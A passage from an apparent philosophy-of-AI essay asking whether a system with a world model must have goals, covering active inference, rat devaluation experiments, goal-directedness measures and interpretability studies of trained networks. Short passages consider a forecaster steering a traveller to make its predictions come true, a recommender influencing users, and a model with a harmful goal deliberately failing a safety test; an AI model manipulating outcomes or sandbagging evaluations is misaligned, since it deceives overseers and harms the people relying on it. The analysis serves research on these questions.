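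In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) defends Strawson with a more ordinary case. A man's best friend has written a paper arguing that a substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. No one could do anything to make it water. Milligan argues that this is a full desire, with a "borrowed seriousness" that comes from the friendship, and that the man needs no disposition to act on it.

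A defender of the action-based theory can answer that the man would act if he believed some action would help. Milligan therefore asks which conditions may count as triggering a disposition someone already has. Following Strawson, he says the trigger cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the opera, since it would applaud if someone first assembled it into an opera lover. Milligan adds that the trigger cannot include changes in a person's beliefs about what is desirable or which actions would achieve it. Without a limit like this, he says, one could credit Gandhi with a disposition to murder, because Gandhi would have murdered if he had come to think it right.

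The second limit seems too strict where it concerns means. A thirsty traveller who doesn't know about the well behind the inn will go to it as soon as he hears of it, and predicting this is one of the main reasons for saying that he wants water. Milligan would say that the traveller has only a disposition to acquire a disposition, and he cites Michael Smith as a critic who regards this distinction as a quibble. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions behind objections to the action-based view, so the Weather Watchers may be less damaging to it than they appear.

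Strawson's limit is more convincing, and it applies directly to predictors. An engineer who connected a forecaster to a planner with a utility function would be turning it into part of an agent. That the forecaster would then pursue goals does not show that it already has a hidden tendency to pursue them, just as the opera lover does not show that the chemicals had a hidden tendency to love opera.

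A creature that cannot act and one that doesn't care would behave differently if each were given a lever that controlled the weather and the ability to pull it. Strawson's Weather Watchers would learn what the lever did and start pulling it for sunshine. The creatures without standards would only learn to predict the weather with the lever up and with the lever down. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes the merely behavioural sense of wanting something, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Before they have the lever, Strawson's creatures want sunshine only in the second sense, and the others don't want it in either sense.

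### Whether content depends on needs

One argument that a pure knower is impossible starts from what makes a state represent anything. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its biological function. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark moving things, and the visual state that triggers the snap occurs in response to both flies and pellets that an experimenter throws past it. On a common version of the theory, the state is about food because snapping helps the frog only when the thing is food, and evolution kept the mechanism for that benefit. If the thing is a pellet, the frog has misrepresented it.

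The argument against a pure knower is that a state represents the world only if it can be wrong, and it can be wrong only if something uses it for a purpose that depends on its being right. That user must be able to succeed or fail, which means that it has needs. A system with no needs would therefore represent nothing and have no world model. Papineau has defended a version that ties belief especially closely to desire. In his version, a belief is true in the circumstances where the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires behind them. If that is how beliefs get their content, a being without desires has no beliefs.

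However, something can have needs without having desires. A plant needs water, and Sterelny describes animals that rely on drives without representing their goals. The general form of the argument therefore shows at most that a system that models the world must have needs. Only a stronger version, like Papineau's, would rule out beliefs without desires.

The user of a model also need not be the modeller. A tide table can be wrong, and sailors who rely on it may run aground, but the table has no needs. Likewise, the forecaster's estimate of 0.75 for the bridge is useful to the traveller. A defender of teleosemantics may answer that the table has only derived content, which comes from the people who made it and read it, and that the same is true of the forecaster. That may be correct, but Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model requires only accuracy, so a system can contain one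 whether the model's content is derived or original.

Some teleosemantic theories also allow accuracy as a simpler standard of success. One part of the forecaster estimates the chance of a flood, and another part uses that estimate to calculate the chance of arriving on time. If engineers built or trained the second part to produce accurate numbers, it counts as a user of the flood estimate and succeeds when its own number is accurate. The flood estimate can then be wrong even if the system has no preference about floods or arrivals. The defender would have to show that accuracy can't be the relevant kind of success, which seems hard to do without assuming that all representation serves an agent.

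### Choosing what to compute

Another argument is that no real system can compute everything. The forecaster has limited time before the traveller leaves, so it can run only some of the possible calculations. If it selects them because they will improve the forecast, it is already selecting actions for the sake of an outcome. On this argument, a system could model the world and want nothing only if it knew everything at once, because it would then have no calculations to select.

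The bridge example shows what such selection might look like. If $f$ is the chance of a flood, the chance of arriving on time by the bridge is $0.9 - 0.6f$. Suppose the estimate of $f$ may be off by 0.10, and the figure of 0.9 for dry days may be off by 0.04. The first error would change the forecast by 0.06. The second would change it by only 0.03, because it matters only on the three days in four when the ground stays dry. A forecaster with time to check only one number should therefore check the chance of a flood.

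An engineer could program the forecaster to always check the river first. It would then make the right calculation without comparing the results of different ones. Many systems work this way, performing a fixed sequence of operations on whatever input they receive. Limited computing power prevents a system from running every calculation, but it doesn't require the system to choose which ones to run.

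It is also not obvious that every choice of what to think about is an action. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), Strawson later argued that few mental events are actions, because people do not intentionally control the results of their thinking, such as what conclusion they reach. But he does count preparing one's mind to receive thoughts as an action, and setting oneself to think about the flood rather than the bridge looks like an example. His view is therefore compatible with the strongest part of the argument.

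A forecaster that compares possible calculations and picks the one with the best expected effect on accuracy is a planner whose actions are calculations, so it is goal-directed to some degree. But its objective concerns the accuracy of its own estimate, which it can pursue without preferring that the river flood or that the traveller arrive. Attention alone doesn't create such a preference either. T. M. Scanlon has proposed that, in one sense of "desire", someone desires a thing when their attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. The forecaster attends to the flood because the flood affects its answer, not because anything seems to count in favour of a flood.

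The concession matters more when a system can improve its forecast in ways other than calculation. If it could send out a boat to measure the river, or ask the traveller to wait until the forecast was more certain, it would be choosing among effects on the world. It could even make the river easier to predict, for instance by closing a sluice upstream. An aim that is harmless in a system that can choose only its own calculations may therefore lead a system with more options to interfere with what it is predicting.

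### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, seems to join prediction and wanting more closely than the Humean picture allows. It describes an agent by a generative model of how hidden states of the world change and what observations they produce. The agent's preferences are prior probabilities over observations, not a separate reward function (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, *Active Inference*, 2026). An agent that prefers to be warm has a model that assigns high probability to feeling warm, and it picks actions that bring its predicted observations close to its preferred ones.

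The quantity it minimises in choosing an action is called expected free energy. If the traveller can tell for certain whether he is late, then for each route $a$ it reduces to

$$G(a) = \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(o \mid a)}{C(o)},$$

where $Q(o \mid a)$ is the predicted probability of each outcome (on time or late) and $C(o)$ is the probability that the preferences assign to it. The predictions are the same as before, 0.75 for arriving on time by the bridge and 0.60 by the road. The table shows how the choice depends on the preferences.

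| Probability that the preferences give to being on time | $G$ for the bridge | $G$ for the road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.56 | Bridge |
| 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.14 | Road |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 | Road |

Someone who denies that a pure knower is possible can argue from this that wanting is a kind of predicting. If preferences are part of the generative model, and perception and action both work by minimising free energy, then a system with a generative model already has what wanting requires. The last row seems to support this argument, because the agent still chooses a route even when it has no preference between being on time and being late. It takes the road because the outcome there is less certain, so it expects to learn more.

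The first two rows count against the argument, though. As with the two planners in the bridge example, only the preferences differ, not the predictions. Preferences are written as probabilities, but, as Wilson and colleagues themselves say, they play a different role from beliefs. Some theorists have tried to reduce everything to one class of expectation, and critics have called the result a "desert landscape" with no desires in it. Wilson and colleagues hold that active inference avoids this criticism because it separates beliefs about hidden states from preferences over observations, so an agent can believe that it is cold while wanting to be warm.

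The last row shows that an agent selecting actions by this rule remains curious when it has no other preferences. But a system can use a generative model only to infer the state of the world and predict what comes next. Such a system never compares actions, so there is no choice for curiosity to influence. Turning the model into an agent requires adding a set of actions and a rule for choosing among them.

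Critics of the theory often raise the dark-room problem. If an animal's only aim were to avoid surprising sensations, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing would surprise it. Real animals leave dark rooms to look for food. The usual reply, given by Karl Friston (the theory's founder and one of Wilson's co-authors) with others, is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal whose model assigns high probability to being fed and active would find it very surprising to starve in the dark, so it goes out.

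This reply solves the problem by giving the animal a special kind of expectation. Ordinary expectations change with the evidence, so an animal that had gone hungry for a week would come to expect hunger and would then have no reason to leave. For the reply to work, the animal must keep "expecting" food however long it has gone without any, and act to make the expectation come true. Such an expectation is effectively a desire, because it has the world-to-mind direction of fit.

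Curiosity could also explain why the animal would leave the room, since the rule in the table favours actions that give information. But it doesn't explain why the animal goes toward food rather than toward whatever is most informative. Either way, accurate prediction alone doesn't account for what animals want, so evolution or a person has to add the preferences to the model.

Wilson and colleagues also propose to measure agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its anticipated observations. In a simple T-shaped maze, they alter the generative model to produce agents with zero, intermediate and high agency. If no action would change what a system expects to observe, its empowerment is zero, however good its model is, so by this measure having a generative model is not enough for agency. But empowerment measures control, not wanting.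 Strawson's Weather Watchers would also score zero, even though they want the sun to shine.

### From what is conceivable to what is likely

None of these arguments shows that a pure knower is impossible, so the sufficiency reading fails as a claim about concepts. How much follows from this depends on what desire is. The philosophers Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder treat it as a natural kind, which science has to identify, as chemists identified water. Schroeder identifies it with a form of learning driven by reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, on his theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires, though this sounds outlandish to most people. If desire is a natural kind, intuitions about imaginary creatures are a poor guide to which systems have it.

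On Schroeder's theory, however, the forecaster does not obviously have desires. He holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When the forecaster learns, a procedure compares its estimate with what happened and reduces the error. Neither the traveller's arriving on time nor his arriving late is a reward. Accuracy could count as the reward only if the forecaster represented its own accuracy and learned from that representation, but an outside procedure can calculate the error without the forecaster representing it.

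Even if pure knowers are possible, evolution is very unlikely to produce them. A brain uses energy, and natural selection can preserve an accurate model only if the model improves what the animal does. A creature that modelled its surroundings but didn't care whether it ate would leave no descendants. The Weather Watchers are almost as unlikely to evolve, because selection can't favour accurate thinking if a creature's thoughts make no difference to what happens to it. Every animal known to have a world model also has needs, but we would expect this even if modelling and wanting were entirely separate abilities.

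Engineers can maintain a model because its forecasts are accurate. GraphCast, which predicts the weather, doesn't have to find its own energy to keep running. The evolutionary reason for expecting models and needs to occur together doesn't apply to such a system, so evidence from animals tells us little about it. Training may still give the system goals. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards and what the system learns from, so thought experiments can't settle the question.

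## Tests that tell a goal-directed system from a predictor

The planners in the bridge example have the same model of the river as the forecaster, and they also have an objective and choose a route because of where it leads. Their objective is given in the example, but researchers can't tell whether a rat or a large neural network has one just by looking at it. They therefore change something about the system's situation and check whether its behaviour changes as they would expect if it had a goal.

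### Spoiling the reward

A rat that presses a lever for food may expect and want the food, or it may press only out of habit. Counting lever presses can't show which explanation is right.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested for goal-directed behavior by giving rats an aversion to a food after training. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got another kind for free. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

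Because both groups had acquired an aversion, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The experimenters withheld the food during the test because a rat that pressed and then tasted a disgusting pellet could have learned to stop by trial and error. Without pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Bouton (2021) writes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat presses only if it currently values the pellet.

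A rat acting from habit keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one when pressing brought no food, but less once it delivered pellets again. Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but the amount of practice isn't the only factor. Bouton reports habits after about 360 rewarded presses in some experiments. In others, where a tone signalled that pressing might bring food but only half the tones led to any, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054.

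The devaluation test also works on the traveller. Suppose the market starts to reward people for arriving late, and the traveller's planner gets this information the evening before. It recalculates and picks the road, where his probability of being late is 0.40, compared with 0.25 on the bridge. A model-free learner takes the bridge again and changes only after several trips have gone badly. The forecaster's probabilities of arriving on time stay at 0.75 for the bridge and 0.60 for the road. Devaluation therefore separates the planner from the other two, but it doesn't separate the forecaster from the model-free learner. Changing the facts does, because heavy rain upstream alters the forecast at once but leaves the learner's habit as it was.

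A rat can also fail the test and still have a goal, so failing it is weaker evidence of a habit than passing it is of a goal. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. After a single bout of illness, the rats performed the action closest to the sugar less often. They cut back on the earlier action only if they had tasted the sugar again since the illness, apparently because they had to find out that they no longer liked it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can also make goal-directed actions look like habits in studies of people.

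### Changing what an action does

Experimenters can also provide food just as often when the rat doesn't press the lever. Dickinson's rats stopped pressing when he did this. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* uses this procedure and devaluation together to define goal-directed behaviour. According to *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, changing the lever's effect tests the animal's beliefs, while changing the food's value tests its desires. In that study, rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to the food's value but seemed less sensitive to whether pressing produced it.

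*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that stands on ice between two squares. It slides the way it meant to go with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

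$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that has learned of this heads left. It would also head left if the experimenters usually put the cheese there. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

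A thermostat fails this test. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it turns on the air conditioner when the room is too cold and makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues add that designers who had known about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They similarly say that in reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished policy generally doesn't because it is no longer updated. A planner that can revise its world model is an exception, because it can adapt without retraining.

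Kenton and colleagues also check what happens when an output is disconnected from everything it affects, so that the forecaster doesn't count as an agent just because its numbers change when the bridge gets worse. The check separates the two systems because only the planner adapts its output to what that output will bring about. The forecaster's report would still change with the river if it went into a sealed envelope that nobody opened. But if a guide will take the traveller by the road whatever the planner picks, news about the bridge gives the planner no reason to pick differently.

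But the result depends on which effects one includes. One of the paper's examples is an actor-critic system, in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The paper includes the accuracy of the predictions among the variables and classes the critic as an agent that pursues accuracy. A forecaster that a training process keeps adjusting to improve its score would count as an agent for the same reason. This seems right if it means only that the training selects for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the forecaster prefers one kind of arrival to another.

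### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Dennett took a different approach, which he called the intentional stance. He held that we are justified in crediting a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Levine thinks this is an increasingly useful way to describe AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

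MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. They imagine a family of choosers who all pursue the same utility function $U$ with different degrees of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. In situation $s$, such a chooser takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s])$. When $\beta$ is zero it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a system that makes a single choice among $k$ actions by policy $\pi$,

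$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the imagined chooser. MEG is therefore the amount by which the best-fitting chooser predicts the system better than random guessing does.

Suppose the traveller takes the bridge on eight ordinary days out of ten, and $U$ is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The best-fitting chooser also takes the bridge with probability 0.8. The average log-probability it gives to the traveller's choices is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin toss. His MEG is the difference, 0.19. If he always took the bridge, it would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

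A traveller who takes the bridge out of habit also gets an MEG of 0.69 on ordinary days. The test can distinguish him from a planner only if it includes days when the bridge is the worse choice. Suppose that on half of all days heavy rain cuts the bridge's chance of success to 0.54, below the road's 0.60. The planner switches routes on those days and keeps its 0.69, but the habitual traveller's MEG drops to 0.08. The planner that wants to be late also gets 0.69 when the goal being measured is arriving on time, because it avoids punctuality as reliably as the other planner pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative number instead.

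They also prove that a system's MEG is zero for any outcome it can't affect. The forecaster's MEG for the traveller's arrival is therefore zero as long as nobody acts on its report. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who long for sunshine but can't do anything, would also have a MEG of zero, so the measure can miss a desire its holder can't act on.

One advantage of MEG over the causal definition is that it comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the causal definition requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and that whether the same mouse counts as an agent depends on the labels. But MEG also depends on a choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues advise against computing a language model's MEG with respect to the text it produces, because every system with a fixed response to each situation is maximally goal-directed toward its own outputs.

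A more serious problem is that MEG describes only the situations in which someone has observed the system. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem for the intentional stance generally in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). People who argue that AI could be catastrophic predict that a system, once deployed, will do something new because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system well so far, that gives no reason to expect it to do so in new circumstances. Shah thought one would also need evidence about how the system works inside, what its training favours or how such systems have developed over time. jbkjr replied, and Shah agreed, that the intentional stance still explains what we mean by an agent, and that we can use such evidence to judge when its predictions will carry over to new situations.

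Someone who had watched the habitual traveller only in dry weather would have said that he wanted to be on time, and would have been wrong about what he does in the rain. Even perfect prediction can leave the goal uncertain because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a world model. For example, a traveller who takes the road may want to be on time and expect a flood, or want to be late and expect dry ground.

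### Affordances, goals and intelligence

LawZero's Scientist AI proposal treats goal-directedness as one of three parts of agency. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, defines affordances as the actions open to a system, goal-directedness as its capacity to prefer some outcomes and act accordingly, and intelligence as its ability to learn, remember and reason. Each comes in degrees, and a system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of all three. For example, a language model that can send emails and run code has more affordances than a bathroom scale, which can only display a weight.

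The forecaster may be as intelligent as the planners, since it has the same model. Its only affordance is to report numbers, and it has no preference about the traveller's arrival. Connecting it to the traveller's email account would give it more affordances, but without a preference it would have no reason to use them one way rather than another. The Weather Watchers, by contrast, have preferences but no affordances.

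Fornasiere and colleagues say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another "all else being equal". A chess engine prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier trained to maximise the probability it gives to the correct labels has no such preference, but that one trained with mistakes about one class counted double does. If engineers trained the forecaster with late arrivals counted double, its forecast would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 for the bridge and from 0.60 to 0.43 for the road.

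This forecaster probably has no goal. Its reports are too pessimistic, but they would be just as pessimistic if nobody read them, and its MEG would still be zero. Under both the causal definition and MEG, it has no goal concerning the traveller. The double weight reflects the engineers' preference about mistakes, and its effect on the forecaster is better described as a bias, which can do harm but doesn't lead a system to find new ways of making travellers late.

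### A forecast that changes the traveller's plans

Suppose now that the forecast can affect the journey, because the traveller hears the forecast for the bridge before setting out. If it is encouraging, he leaves at once and arrives on time with probability 0.75, as before. If it is gloomy, he is discouraged, leaves late and arrives on time with probability only 0.20. A forecast of either 0.75 or 0.20 would then be correct if he heard it, because his response would produce the probability it stated.

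| Report | What the traveller does | Chance of arriving on time | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Leaves at once | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | Leaves late | 0.20 | 0.16 |

This is performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes how likely it is to come true. A forecaster that ignores its own influence will make systematic mistakes, but Fornasiere and colleagues point out that one accounting for it may have an incentive to choose the answers that come true. If the forecaster picks the prediction with the smaller expected error, it predicts 0.20 and makes the traveller late.

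The tests give conflicting results for this forecaster. Devaluing punctuality or lateness does not change its report, so a researcher who tested only for goals about the journey would find none. The report would change only if the researcher made accuracy worthless.

The causal definition doesn't give a clear answer either. If travellers stopped reacting to forecasts, this forecaster would change its report to 0.75. But if the chance of arriving on time after an encouraging report rose to 0.85, even a forecaster that wasn't trying to influence anyone would change its report to match. A forecaster whose reports affect the outcome has to account for those effects to be accurate, so doing so doesn't by itself show that it is trying to steer.

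Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a recommender system that chooses what to show people by predicting their clicks with a model of each user. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had earlier proposed this design with other researchers to remove the incentive to change users' opinions. But if engineers build the user model from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, the system's choices adapt to the way recommendations change people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

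In this case, MEG doesn't distinguish the steering forecaster from a harmless one that follows a fixed rule of giving the less extreme of the two correct reports, 0.75. Each forecaster consistently picks one of the two available reports, and each report leads to a different chance of arriving on time, so both forecasters have a MEG of 0.69 for punctuality.

Requiring all else to be equal gives a more useful test. If the chance of arriving on time after a gloomy report is 0.25 instead of 0.20, reports of 0.75 and 0.25 have the same expected error. A forecaster whose only goal is accuracy then has no reason to choose one over the other, but one that preferred the traveller to be late would report 0.25. The test can therefore reveal a preference about the journey separate from accuracy. It can't show that a forecaster is safe to rely on, because a forecaster without such a preference will still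 steer the traveller whenever that makes him easier to predict.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between correct predictions without regard to their consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. They also want to keep incentives to choose predictions for their consequences out of training. In the original case, the least-commitment rule selects 0.75. But a forecaster that follows the rule consistently makes the future less predictable than it could have been, so its behavior looks much like a preference for uncertainty. Telling whether it chooses a report because of the effects would require knowing how it makes the choice.

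### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to apply behavioural tests to language models, usually by giving the model a goal and watching how well it pursues it. Poor results may then reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

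$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}.$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each any number of times, with a typical error of a tenth of the height. In a separate task, the researchers tested how accurately it could measure a single block, then used the results to simulate the towers it should have been able to build. In an invented example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model that could average 17 averages only 16.5. Its goal-directedness would be 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice.

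Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

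This measure captures how fully a system pursues a goal set by someone else. If the task is to forecast accurately, a forecaster that makes full use of its data has a goal-directedness of 1, even if it has no preferences about the effects of its forecasts. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has goals of its own.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in simple grid mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and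 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of these runs, compared with 76 percent in the same maze without a key. Like the rat that presses for a pellet it no longer wants, the model often picks up the key even when it has no use. It may have learned to do this from text in which keys usually matter, although the experiment didn't test this. The model can evidently pursue a goal through an intermediate step, but it also tends to pick up objects that only resemble such steps.

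*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues, in Arghal and colleagues' summary, that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or underspecified, when the system is uncertain, and when several agents interact. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with a harmful goal might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, if that served the goal. This objection applies to any test that relies on behaviour alone, including devaluation. They therefore also examined the model's internal activations and recovered from them a rough map of the maze and some of the model's upcoming moves.

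## World models and look-ahead inside trained neural networks

If researchers can read a map of a maze from a network's activations, the network has information about the maze. Researchers need separate evidence to show that it uses the map to choose its moves, that it looks ahead, or that it has a goal beyond the one in its instructions. Even a network that has a world model and looks ahead may not be pursuing a goal of its own.

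### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some fact about the world from them. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a table of learned weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and converts the result into probabilities:

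$$\text{probabilities} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Suppose a network forecasts when the traveller will reach the market, and a probe can predict from the network's activations whether the river will flood. The network may not use this information. Or the activations may contain only rainfall figures, from which a sufficiently flexible probe calculates whether the river will flood. Ma and Rui (2026) add in *Where's the Plan?* that a flexible probe can score well just by memorising the right labels.

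Interventions test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In activation patching, researchers run the network on descriptions of a dry evening and a wet one, then copy some activations from the wet run into the dry run. If the predicted chance of arriving on time falls, those activations influence the forecast. Researchers also copy in activations from an unrelated input to check that the change isn't just the result of disrupting the network. Another method, steering, takes the average difference between the activations for two kinds of input and adds it to the network's activations during a run.

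### A board inside a predictor

The best-known world model inside a predictor comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

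Probes could nevertheless recover the whole board from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these probes were nonlinear, so the probes, rather than the network, might have computed the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues settled this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that linear probes worked well once they classified pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white.

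There is no sign that this network wanted either side to win. The players in its training games picked at random from the legal moves, so when ten moves are legal, the best prediction gives each one, including blunders, a probability of 0.1. A network that favoured Black would predict less accurately, and training would correct it. The trained network also had no need to look ahead, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current board.

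The Othello network is therefore a real system close to the forecaster, which a defender of the sufficiency reading might have dismissed as a thought experiment. But an Othello board is a very small world, and the network tracks it without simulating a game, so a defender can still say that goals appear in systems with richer models.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the structure of what it represents. Good predictions don't guarantee this. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it became very good at predicting where the planets would go next. They then gave it a little extra training on the forces between the bodies, to see whether it would generalise as Newton's law requires. According to that law,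 the force is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

so doubling the distance $r$ cuts the force to a quarter. The network's forces were badly wrong. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. In Othello, too, they found that networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

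A network can apparently predict orbits using rules that work only for orbits. It may then be unable to predict what would happen if a rocket pushed a planet. A world model in the full sense has to predict the effects of different actions, so accurate forecasts of undisturbed planets are weak evidence of one. However, this network was trained only on orbits, so its failure isn't evidence that large language models lack Newton's law.

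Video models raise the same problem with more complicated scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a place that a person can explore, generating each new frame in response to their movements. It can keep a scene consistent for a few minutes. Chu and colleagues report an intensifying debate over whether such models are genuine simulators or only produce plausible pictures. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a strikingly realistic video model can be unreliable if it loses track of hidden states or causes. For example, a cup shut in a cupboard should still be there when the door opens again.

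Genie 3 has no planner. DeepMind placed a separate agent in some of Genie 3's worlds and gave that agent goals, while Genie 3 received only the agent's actions and generated what followed. To simulate a dog chasing a ball, Genie 3 has to generate the chase accurately, but it doesn't need to prefer that the dog catch the ball.

### One representation with many uses

Some representations in language models are decoupled in Sterelny's sense, since they are not tied to any one response. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, finds them with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the tool identifies the activation pattern that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later.

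In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent as if they were about China. Several different computations were evidently using the same representation of the country.

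The method worked less often across a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that had only a weak pattern before the swap.

The same models also have representations with narrower uses. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal "Spanish" pattern with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing these shared patterns cut multi-step reasoning to near zero but left the model able to speak fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. A model may be able to use information for one purpose but not another,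 like the frogs that use separate visual information to catch prey and avoid obstacles.

These experiments show that a network can combine facts flexibly, but not that it can look ahead, because working out how many legs a spider has isn't simulating a course of events.

### Look-ahead in games

Games are useful for studying look-ahead because researchers know which future moves matter. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. They examined the network without the search, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. Ma and Rui cite the study as mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead.

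Jenner's team patched the activations for individual squares. Patching the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move. A probe also identified that later move with 92 percent accuracy in positions with one clearly best line of play. The network therefore represented a future move and used it in choosing the present one, which is look-ahead by the definition used here. But it was trained to reproduce moves chosen by an explicit search, so it may have learned to look ahead partly by imitating a planner.

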